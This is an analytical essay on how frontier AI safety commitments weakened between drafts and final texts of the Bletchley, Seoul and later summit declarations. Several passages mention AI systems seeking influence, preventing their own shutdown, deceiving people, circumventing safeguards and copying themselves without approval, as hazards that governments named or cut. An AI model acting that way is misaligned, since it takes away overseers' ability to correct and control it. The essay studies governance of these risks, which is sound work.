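# Why Frontier AI Safety Commitments Weaken Between Expert Drafts and Government Declarations

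## The summits, their texts and how to compare them

Governments have met at four international summits on artificial intelligence (AI): Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced at least one written statement for governments to endorse, and at Seoul a group of AI companies also made pledges. The summits grew out of a fear that the most capable AI systems might help people build weapons or might escape human control. Critics often complain that the promises about these dangers have weakened from one summit to the next, and that they also weaken between draft and signature. Checking this takes some care because the texts differ in their authors, signatories and legal weight.

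### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A committee of the House of Lords proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI as early as 2018. Nothing came of the proposal until the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT had made the technology famous and the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that the UK could lead an international meeting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes this history and the dispute that followed over whether to invite China. Hawks in Sunak's party opposed an invitation, but his own team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China attended and endorsed the resulting agreement. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. Around the time of the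 summit, the UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

The UK wanted follow-ups to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley every six months, according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, Bloomberg, 2023). The second meeting kept to that timetable. South Korea and the UK hosted it together on 21 and 22 May 2024 as the AI Seoul Summit, which dropped "Safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a "mini summit" at which leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, with China invited only to the ministers' meeting. The two groups signed different texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul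 Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU for the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU for the longer ministers' statement, with China on neither list.

France hosted the third summit, with India as co-chair, on 10 and 11 February 2025, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. It drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley had room for about 100 people. Trust in AI was one of its five themes. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the new name reflected a shift from safety towards the adoption of AI. CSIS counted 61 signatories to the summit's declaration, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

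Both returned for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which India held from 16 to 20 February 2026. ThePrint (2026) reported that 88 countries had endorsed the declaration, including the US, the UK and China. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a later count of 91 countries and international organisations. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (La Télé, *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève*, 2026).

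### Four kinds of text

Governments tend to present a summit's results as one package. After Bletchley, a minister's statement to the UK Parliament covered the declaration, a planned scientific report and the safety policies that companies had published beforehand. Different people write these documents, and the consequences of ignoring them also differ.

Scientists write the expert report. Before Bletchley, the UK proposed that attending countries nominate academics to a panel that would summarise existing research each year without producing new findings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the work. An interim version appeared for Seoul, and the first full International AI Safety Report came out a week before Paris. The report contains findings but no promises, so a government can disregard it without breaking a commitment. Doing so has few consequences,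 except that the government can perhaps no longer claim it did not know.

Officials write the declarations on behalf of ministers or heads of government. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet, has treated the declarations of all four summits as "non-binding instruments", most recently in its *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). A government that ignores its own declaration therefore breaks no law, but it can face political pressure when other signatories, journalists and opposition parties quote the text back. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an observer of Bletchley suggested that the word "summit" raised false hopes, because Europeans associate it with exhausted leaders negotiating a binding agreement until four in the morning.

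At the Seoul summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. In the full text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the commitments are voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking them. Companies may also change their approach later if they explain the change publicly. However, each firm promised to publish a particular kind of document before the Paris summit, and outsiders can check whether that document exists.

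Legislatures pass binding laws, which regulators enforce against companies that disregard them. The main example from these years is the EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024 after hard bargaining between the European Commission, the Parliament and the member states. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the negotiators were considering special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Ritchie and colleagues note that the initial definition covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Only a handful of models met this definition at the time.

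The scientific report and the declaration are separate documents. Bengio's panel writes the report, and host government officials write the first draft of the declaration, so the declaration is not a scientists' draft that diplomats have diluted.

### How a declaration comes about

The host government convenes a summit, sets its agenda and circulates the first draft. Officials from other countries comment, the host revises, and each government then decides whether to sign. A majority cannot bind a government that objects, as the American and British refusals to sign in Paris showed.

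The final work on the Bletchley declaration took about two weeks. Milligan and Deutsch saw a draft dated 16 October 2023 that had gone to the attendees, and a separate document showing that officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October. Sunak's advisers meanwhile travelled to China, the EU and the US to seek agreement, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023) records that the EU's member states voted in writing from 27 to 30 October, all in favour. The UK announced the declaration on 1 November.

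EU documents give the closest public view of the commenting stage. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) shows how little time there was before the Seoul summit. The Commission, the EU's executive, presented drafts to member states' officials on 8 May 2024, took written comments, and returned with revised texts on 13 May, eight days before the summit opened. It had learned late that the organisers wanted signatures. The note also includes a proposal to let the Commission accept further edits, provided they did not change the substance of the EU's positions.

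The drafting period before Paris was longer. Member states' officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and received the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The New Delhi text was still changing in the week before the summit. A revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), sent to delegations on 10 February 2026, had a blank for the number of participating countries and the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names.

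### Frontier AI, thresholds, safety frameworks and loss of control

**Frontier AI** means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. The companies at Seoul adopted a definition like this, and the governments at Bletchley used a similar one that also covered specialised systems that could cause harm. Under this relative definition, a model at the frontier in November 2023 no longer counts as frontier AI. Some researchers define the term by danger instead. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), for example, defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A model some way behind the leaders may still be dangerous, but summit promises about "frontier AI" may not cover it because they follow the relative definition.

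A **threshold** is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers a specified response. For example, a company might decide that if a model gives untrained people substantial help towards making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until the safeguards have passed a test. The Seoul commitments let a company define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by the safeguards and setting around the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. The 10²⁵ figure in the EU's law is also a threshold. It is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can calculate whether a model crosses it before testing the finished model.

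A **safety framework** is a document in which a company publishes its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for those capabilities, and what it does if it finds them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared several of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards fall short, and that testing typically takes place during training, before release and after release.

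**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase does not appear in the Bletchley declaration or the Seoul texts. Governments at Bletchley wrote of "issues of control". The ministers at Seoul came closer to a definition by describing a model able to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They counted this, along with help in making chemical or biological weapons, among the **severe risks**, the Seoul term for the gravest harms.

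### Six questions for every text

Words like "trustworthy" appear in all of these documents, so general impressions are a poor way to compare them. Six details show the differences: which hazard is named, how grave the signatories consider it, who must act, how strong the verb is, what event triggers the action, and the deadline.

The verb needs the most explaining. A government that *commits* to an action promises to do it. One that *resolves* to act declares its determination, and one that *plans* to act states an intention that may change. A government that *encourages* an action leaves it to somebody else, and one that *notes* something only acknowledges that it exists. Diplomats choose these verbs deliberately, and they can also soften a strong one with a qualifier. For example, the phrase "as appropriate", common in the summit texts, leaves the decision to whoever was supposed to act.

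Two invented sentences show how to apply the questions. The strong one reads: "We commit to pass laws by 31 December 2027 that forbid the release of any AI model which, in independent tests, gives untrained people substantial help in making a biological weapon capable of mass death." The weak one reads: "We note the importance of encouraging all relevant actors to consider appropriate responses to the potential challenges of AI."

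| Question | Strong sentence | Weak sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazard? | Help in making a biological weapon | "Potential challenges" |
| How grave? | Mass death | No indication |
| Who must act? | The signatory governments, by passing laws | "All relevant actors" |
| How strong is the verb? | Commit | Note, then encourage, then consider |
| What triggers action? | A result in independent tests | Nothing |
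| By when? | 31 December 2027 | No date |

Most sentences are strong in some respects and weak in others. The Seoul ministers declared themselves "committed" to "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation", which pairs the strongest verb with an aim too vague for anyone to show they had failed. Elsewhere in the same statement they only "plan" to work on thresholds, but they set the Paris summit as a target date, so readers can check whether they did it. The six answers therefore do not add up to a single score. A text weakens when it becomes less specific about the hazard, the actor, the action, the trigger or the date, or when it replaces a stronger verb with a weaker one. It can weaken on one of these counts while gaining on another.

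### Draft against final, summit against summit

People who say that summit texts have weakened may be making either of two comparisons. The first compares a draft with the final text of the same summit. The host and agenda are the same, so if a phrase is missing, someone removed it between the two versions. The second compares one summit's text with the next, when the host, agenda, signatories and technology have all changed. The later text may have said little about safety from the start, without anyone cutting anything. The Paris draft of 30 January 2025, which the AI policy publication Transformer printed in full in *Leaked*, already had just one short paragraph on safety.

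At the Seoul summit, leaders signed a general declaration and ministers signed a more detailed statement. The ministers' statement is the better match for Bletchley by membership, because 25 of Bletchley's 28 countries signed it, all but Brazil, China and Ireland. Comparing Bletchley only with the leaders' declaration shows a sharper drop in detail than comparing it with both Seoul texts.

None of the three drafts is certain to be the host's opening text. EU officials had already discussed versions of the Paris text on 14 and 21 January, before the draft of 30 January, and the New Delhi draft of 10 February is marked "revised" on its cover sheet. The October 2023 draft for Bletchley is public only in the excerpts that Milligan and Deutsch quoted, so a phrase that appears in the final text but not in the excerpts may have been in the draft.

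A reader can often date an edit to within a week or two, but it is harder to find out which government wanted it. The Council's notes on Seoul and Paris record that the final versions reflected feedback from the delegations, but not which delegation asked for which change.

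## The Bletchley Declaration: the October 2023 draft and the final text

Milligan and Deutsch quoted seven full or partial sentences from the Bletchley draft of 16 October 2023. Each has a recognisable counterpart in the declaration that the UK government published on 1 November. The negotiators kept the warning of catastrophe but softened most of the language about danger. The largest change was to the description of how people might lose control of an AI system.

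### Nine days of editing

The negotiators probably made these changes by 25 October, when the EU had a "final version of the communiqué", according to the catalogue entry for the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023). The Council's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) shows that in the written vote that opened two days later, member states could answer only yes or no, although they could attach a statement. The Council has not released the 25 October version, so outsiders cannot check that it matches the published declaration word for word. A substantial change after the vote would presumably have needed another vote.

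Ministers therefore arrived at Bletchley Park with the wording already settled, so events at the summit, such as the speeches or the American announcement of a safety institute, cannot explain the edits.

### The passages side by side

| Draft of 16 October | Final text | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely | AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely | Weaker verb |
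| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control | Less grave and less certain |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Less specific hazard |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Slightly graver |
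| "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" | Less specific hazard |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" | Less specific action |
| Developers' responsibility for "the safety of these capabilities" | Developers' responsibility for "the safety of these AI systems" | Broader responsibility |

The third row matters most. The draft describes an AI system that tries to gain influence at people's expense. A tester could look for that behaviour, for example by checking whether a model tries to obtain passwords it does not need or to prevent its own shutdown. The final wording refers to alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. An "issue of control relating to alignment" could be a system that escapes its developers or a customer-service chatbot that ignores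 an instruction.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording. It covers systems that cause damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal without seeking influence, and it fits the evidence available in 2023 somewhat better. On the summit's first day, a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight. An official who wanted a cautious and accurate text could have made this edit in good faith. It is still a weakening, because a reader of the final text can no longer tell which behaviour worried the drafters.

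The word "dangerous" appeared in four of the seven quoted draft passages but does not appear in the final declaration. In three of those passages, the negotiators wrote about harm instead, as in "potentially harmful capabilities", and little was lost. In the sentence on catastrophe, however, they replaced "dangerous" with "significant". A model's most significant capability might be translation or programming, so the final sentence no longer identifies the kind of capability that would cause the harm. The negotiators also made that sentence slightly stronger by changing "significant harm" to "serious harm", which usually means something worse.

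An evaluation metric is a measure used to score a model in a test. If the metric is clear, outsiders can see what it measures and whether a model has passed. An "appropriate" metric may also be clear, but the word lets each country decide whether it has to be. "Appropriate" occurs nine times in the final declaration, counting "context-appropriate". Its most consequential use is in the governments' main promise on frontier AI, where they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. No excerpt from the draft covers this promise, so the qualifier may have been there from the start. The draft did contain other hedges, including "may seek" and "context-appropriate transparency".

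The change from "must" to "should" probably matters less than it appears to, because it comes in a general statement in the opening paragraph about how AI ought to be built, and neither version assigns the duty to anyone.

These seven passages are also a biased sample. Journalists quote the most striking lines of a leaked document, which have the most room to become milder. They would not have quoted dull sentences that became sharper in the final text. The comparison is good evidence that the negotiators softened particular warnings, but it does not show whether the declaration as a whole became weaker.

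### What survived and what the final text covers

The final text kept the word "catastrophic", which Bloomberg had used in its headline. It also kept the special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and the "particularly strong responsibility" of companies that develop the most powerful systems. China, the United States, India and the EU thus all endorsed the statement that AI models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident.

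The final text is more precise than the draft in its sentence on frontier risks. The draft referred to "the 'frontier' of general-purpose AI" without explaining the term, while the final text defines it by comparison with the most advanced existing models. The negotiators also added that poorly understood capabilities are "hard to predict", which gives a reason for acting before the harm is visible.

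The declaration covers several subjects that do not appear in any published excerpt of the draft. One paragraph mentions AI in housing, employment and justice. Another lists human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues to address, and raises concern about deceptive content. A later paragraph welcomes policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. Negotiators may have added these passages after 16 October, or the draft may already have contained them. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the draft dwelt on the "transformative opportunities" of AI in health, education, science and clean energy, so the UK had never planned a text solely about danger.

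Alongside these subjects, the frontier risks still have a full paragraph and a separate agenda for cooperation. That agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies" in each country. It contains no threshold and no deadline apart from the hope of meeting again in 2024. The governments encourage companies to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities, but do not commit to requiring it.

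### Who wanted the changes

No public source ties any of these edits to a particular government. The negotiators and the main parties' goals are known, and those goals make some explanations more plausible than others.

Sunak's two representatives for the summit were Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a senior official. Clifford was his "sherpa", the official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf. Black had already been the British sherpa for the G7 and G20, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*. The UK controlled the drafting, so its officials must at least have accepted every change.

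In *Matt Clifford*, a later ChinaTalk interview, Clifford described two separate aims for Bletchley. One was a "truly global" agreement, which the team had expected to be "thin" from the beginning. The other was cooperation among Western countries, which he considered "quite thick and getting thicker". When the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that it was easy to get countries to call a new technology important, Clifford thought the point was fair. He did not discuss individual phrases, but his account suggests that the British team valued the agreement's breadth over its detail and would have given up some sharp wording to keep a signatory.

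Such a concession would most obviously have been made to China. Clifford, who was among the officials who travelled to Beijing to discuss the summit, recalled "pushing on an open door". His hosts at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, were evidently willing to talk about loss of control, since their presentation on safety covered AI systems copying and improving themselves, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But researchers do not negotiate for their government, and Clifford's account does not cover what Chinese diplomats said about the draft.

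On 17 October, the day after the date on the draft, the US announced tighter limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China (Henshall, 2023, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). China endorsed the declaration anyway. Clifford thought this was because China felt far behind in AI that autumn and had reason to join the conversation. He doubted that the UK could have obtained even this thin agreement six months later, when Chinese confidence had recovered.

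At the opening session, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. He also defended the open release of models, which lets anyone download and run them. The declaration's passages on inclusion and developing countries fit his first point well, and would also have suited Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, which all endorsed the text.

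The European Commission's aims are better documented because Milligan and Deutsch saw papers describing them. The Commission wanted a process for international cooperation on frontier safety and a summit approach consistent with the EU's own AI legislation. The final text allows countries to classify risks according to their "applicable legal frameworks", which suited the EU, whose AI Act sorts systems by level of risk. But the Commission also wanted attention to the possible loss of human control over advanced systems, so it is an unlikely source of the vaguer language on control.

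The United States was preparing its own safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November, a day before the UK formally launched the British one, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. The American institute was to turn an existing government framework for managing AI risks into practical tests and guidance, while the British one would examine new models and do research. A declaration based on "respective" national policies left room for both institutes. Such a declaration would have been harder to reconcile with a single international testing body, but there is no sign that the October draft proposed one.

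France had a commercial reason to resist strong language about frontier models. Mistral AI, a Paris company only months old, had raised $113 million and planned to release its models openly, and open-source AI was a core element of the national strategy, as CSIS explained. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that France endorsed the declaration but then resisted the American and British focus on frontier risks once that focus began to shape policy. This evidence does not show what French officials asked for in October. The final declaration does not mention open release, an omission that suited both France and China, but the draft may not have mentioned it either.

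With so many possible authors, the need for agreement is a better explanation than the wishes of any one country. The UK's documents from the same week support this. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) uses the phrase "loss of control", which is missing from the declaration. The notes on Teo's roundtable went further, reporting that the group could not rule out that future frontier AI might pose an existential threat, and thought a pause in some aspects of its development might be suitable. The British government was willing to publish blunt language in texts that needed no other country's endorsement, though it is easier to be blunt in texts like these, which report discussions and promise nothing.

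### The testing agreement of the second day

The Western cooperation that Clifford described took shape on 2 November, when a smaller group met to discuss government testing of AI models. The group included ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. China was not on the list. Meyer (2023) reported in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* that Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had warned that China might not belong in sessions for "like-minded countries".

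Until then, companies had largely tested their own models, and Sunak argued that they should not "mark their own homework" (quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, 2023). The meeting produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a document of about two pages that is more specific than the declaration. Under it, outside evaluators should test frontier models for harmful capabilities before and after release, with particular attention to national security and public safety. The governments of the countries where companies develop the models should make sure this happens. Governments should then share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model will be used.

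The wording commits governments to much less than the plan describes. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in testing and "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in the staff and science it requires. They say only that they "will plan to collaborate" with one another. The statement does not oblige companies to hand over models or explain what should happen if a model fails. The only task with a rough date was for the UK's new institute to have its evaluation process ready for the models expected in 2024.

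British officials described the outcome in stronger terms than the statement supports. In the chair's summary, they wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In its press release, the UK government claimed a shift away from companies having sole responsibility for judging the safety of their models. Readers who saw only the summary or the headlines would have expected a firmer commitment than the governments made.

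The UK issued the outcome as a chair's statement, a text that the host publishes on its own authority to record what participants agreed. No source gives the reason for this choice, but it avoided two problems. Eighteen of the 28 countries that endorsed the declaration were not party to the testing plan, so a formal declaration on testing would have either required their consent or exposed a split on the summit's second day. The participants also included companies, which do not normally sign declarations between governments. A chair's statement could record everyone's position without asking anyone to sign. However, this meant that no government had formally endorsed the words, which made it easier for a later government to treat them as a British account of a meeting.

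Participants also raised stronger ideas, which the UK listed in the chair's summary for discussion at later summits. Several wanted to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. Another proposal was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, either for all current models or for those that cross a capability threshold. Others suggested government tests early in training and an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. These ideas do not count as cuts from the declaration, because its wording had been final for a week when participants discussed them, and the summary does not record how many governments supported each one.

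### The complaint about present harms

Some critics thought the summit paid too much attention to frontier risks. Civil society groups complained that the organisers had shut them out, according to Meyer, although the declaration gives civil society a role in AI safety. The disagreement also came up at the summit, where a roundtable chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University concluded that AI's effects on society were already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group deliberately used a phrase that others reserved for future systems.

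Defenders of the summit answered that other institutions were already handling these problems. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that Bletchley's narrow focus complemented work on wider social issues at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. The UK added in the chair's summary that working on frontier risks does not prevent governments from dealing with present ones. Many participants wanted both done at once.

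The reply is convincing about the division of labour, since one two-day meeting could not cover every effect of AI. It is less convincing about the declaration, in which governments affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing bias, privacy and human rights but mostly "welcome" efforts under way elsewhere. On frontier risks, they at least "resolve" to cooperate and set out an agenda. Critics who wanted action on present harms gained several lines of text but almost no commitments. The final text keeps the agenda of those most worried about frontier AI but omits the draft's plainest description of what they feared.

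## The Seoul government texts: severe risks and a promise of thresholds

Six months after Bletchley, ministers at Seoul named deception and unauthorised self-copying among the ways a frontier model could evade human oversight. This resembles part of the description that negotiators had cut from the Bletchley draft. A day earlier, a smaller group of leaders had signed much vaguer texts, so whether Seoul weakened Bletchley's language depends on which Seoul document one reads.

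The leaders signed the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, on 21 May 2024. The ministers' statement followed on 22 May. No drafts of these three texts are public, so readers can compare the final versions with the Bletchley Declaration and with one another, but cannot see what the negotiators cut.

### What the leaders signed

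In the text that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces, the leaders at Seoul give frontier AI one sentence, while governments at Bletchley gave frontier risks a full paragraph. The Seoul leaders recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, where the Bletchley text had "particularly strong responsibility". They only "note" the companies' safety commitments, without endorsing them or offering to check whether the companies keep them.

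The leaders' text is plainly weaker than Bletchley in describing the hazard and its gravity. The leaders wrote of a "broad range of risks" without mentioning weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not rank them. Even in the annex, which is about safety, they described safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation".

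The leaders gave political backing to the new AI safety institutes, and in the annex they stated a "shared ambition" to build an international network. They also acknowledged the British chair's statement on testing from the second day of the Bletchley summit. This fell well short of adopting the testing plan, but it made the chair's statement slightly harder to dismiss as a purely British account.

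### What the ministers added

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) puts six paragraphs on safety ahead of four on innovation and three on inclusivity. In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. At Bletchley, governments had only expressed concern about "biotechnology". Researchers can test for the assistance described in the new wording with a human uplift study, which compares how people perform a relevant task with and without the model's help. The limit to non-state actors leaves out governments' own weapons programmes, which perhaps made the paragraph easier for governments to sign.

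Paragraph 1.4 covers a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers' examples were circumventing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and replicating or adapting without human approval. A capability is something a model can do if a person asks or pushes it to, while a propensity is something it tends to do without being asked. The Bletchley draft's line on influence-seeking AI described a propensity, and the final declaration made that description vaguer. India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, which had endorsed the vaguer version, now accepted a more precise one.

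China had endorsed Bletchley but did not sign at Seoul. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that it stayed outside the agreement. There is little evidence that the language on control became clearer because China was no longer a signatory, since neither account gives China's reason for not signing or identifies any paragraphs it disliked.

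The ministers also said more about their own part than the Bletchley Declaration did. In paragraph 1.2 they recognised a role in establishing frameworks to manage frontier risks within their jurisdictions, and in promoting outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. They listed criteria for judging a model, including how well its safeguards resist attack, where a company deploys it and how many people it reaches. Under these criteria, two copies of the same model could present different risks.

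The statement is weaker in other places. Cybersecurity, which Bletchley had singled out alongside biotechnology, is missing from the severe risks. The ministers used their firmest verb, "committed", four times, twice on innovation and twice on inclusivity, but never in the safety paragraphs, where they mostly recognised, acknowledged, affirmed and encouraged. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release issued the same day, obscured this difference by saying that countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards". In the statement, the ministers only acknowledged that preventing misuse and misalignment was necessary, "including by working with" developers.

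### "Severe" instead of "catastrophic"

The word "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the three Seoul texts. The ministers wrote "severe" instead, which is milder in ordinary English. The governments' admission at Bletchley that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore missing from the Seoul texts.

The Seoul wording is more useful to people who design tests, however. Bletchley's "most significant capabilities" gave them nothing specific to look for, whereas the Seoul ministers applied "severe" to two described groups of capabilities and added the condition "without appropriate mitigations". The wording is less useful in a debate about whether expensive precautions are worthwhile, because the answer depends on how bad the harm could be.

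Neither word comes with a scale. An attack that kills twenty people and one that kills twenty million could both be severe. This mattered little at Bletchley, where no action depended on it, but the ministers at Seoul wanted to find the level at which risk becomes severe. A month later, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addressed the underlying question of what level of risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, a standard quoted in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The ministers at Seoul gave neither a probability nor an amount of harm.

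### The promise in paragraph W3

The ministers set out their plan to find such a level in one long sentence in paragraph W3, near the end of their statement. It is the only task they set themselves that has a target date.

| Words in W3 | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "We" | The ministers of 27 countries and the EU's representative | Which of them leads the work |
| "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia" | An intention to involve outsiders, including companies | Which outsiders, and who decides if they disagree |
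| "to identify thresholds" | The task is to find levels at which risk would be severe | Whether all countries would use the same levels |
| "absent appropriate mitigations" | The level refers to a model without adequate safeguards | Which safeguards are adequate |
| "to define frontier AI model or system capabilities" | A second task, describing the dangerous abilities | How to measure them |
| "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" | The intended product is a set of proposals | Who considers them, and whether anyone adopts them |
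| "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France" | A target of February 2025 | What happens if governments miss it |

The date applies only to the ambition, so a government that produced nothing by February 2025 would not have broken a commitment. The ministers appointed no working group and did not commit to reporting on progress in Paris. They could have used a firmer verb, as they did in the previous paragraph, where they "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports.

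W3 also omits the response that a threshold is supposed to trigger. The ministers planned to identify the point at which risk becomes severe, but did not say what a government or company should do at that point, so delivering everything in W3 on time would still have left them without an agreed response.

The British government and the press described a stronger promise than the ministers had made. The British press release said countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not called them shared. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said countries would "set" thresholds, while the ministers had planned to "identify" them and develop proposals. The Independent told readers to expect an "internationally recognised threshold". Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, went further. Many researchers use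 "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, but the thresholds in W3 explicitly depend on safeguards.

### What governments did before Paris

W3 does not mention the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, but most of the visible work took place there. Its staff opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024. *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* lists Seoul first among the developments behind the consultation. The staff asked what governments should base thresholds on, how to measure real systems against them and what to require of systems that exceed them. They extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, and 45 people took part.

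The OECD and academic partners also surveyed experts. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people and received answers from 166, about a quarter of whom worked in the public sector. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments alone do so (−0.42).

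Respondents from companies disagreed most with the others about computing power. They leaned slightly against using the amount of computation in training to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others tended to favour it (0.79). Both groups agreed on average that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, but company respondents agreed much less strongly (0.5 against 1.33). Most respondents wanted companies to disclose breaches publicly, but they did not agree on what else a company should do, a question the ministers had left out.

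The survey did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea. Some of the OECD's experts raised that question when they discussed the preliminary results on 14 November 2024. According to the meeting summary (OECD, 2025), participants suggested that thresholds suit risks that rise steeply beyond a certain value, as with speed limits, and may not suit others. Some also pointed to a "significant gap" between what researchers can measure and what they would like to measure. Schuett and colleagues published the full results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit and too late to serve as the proposals foreseen in W3. The results were also a record of opinions, with no recommended threshold.

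The British government concentrated on the companies. Its AI safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November. UK AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* describes an invitation-only event for about 100 people and places it on the "Road to France". The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* lists methods for setting risk thresholds among the possible topics, but the event's purpose was to help companies write their own safety frameworks. This work was useful, but it left companies to choose the thresholds, the option the OECD's respondents liked least.

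The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in the same week and agreed on six key aspects of risk assessment. In its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the network committed to building a "shared scientific basis" for such assessments. An institute needs this basis before it can say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but where to set the threshold is a political choice about how much risk to accept.

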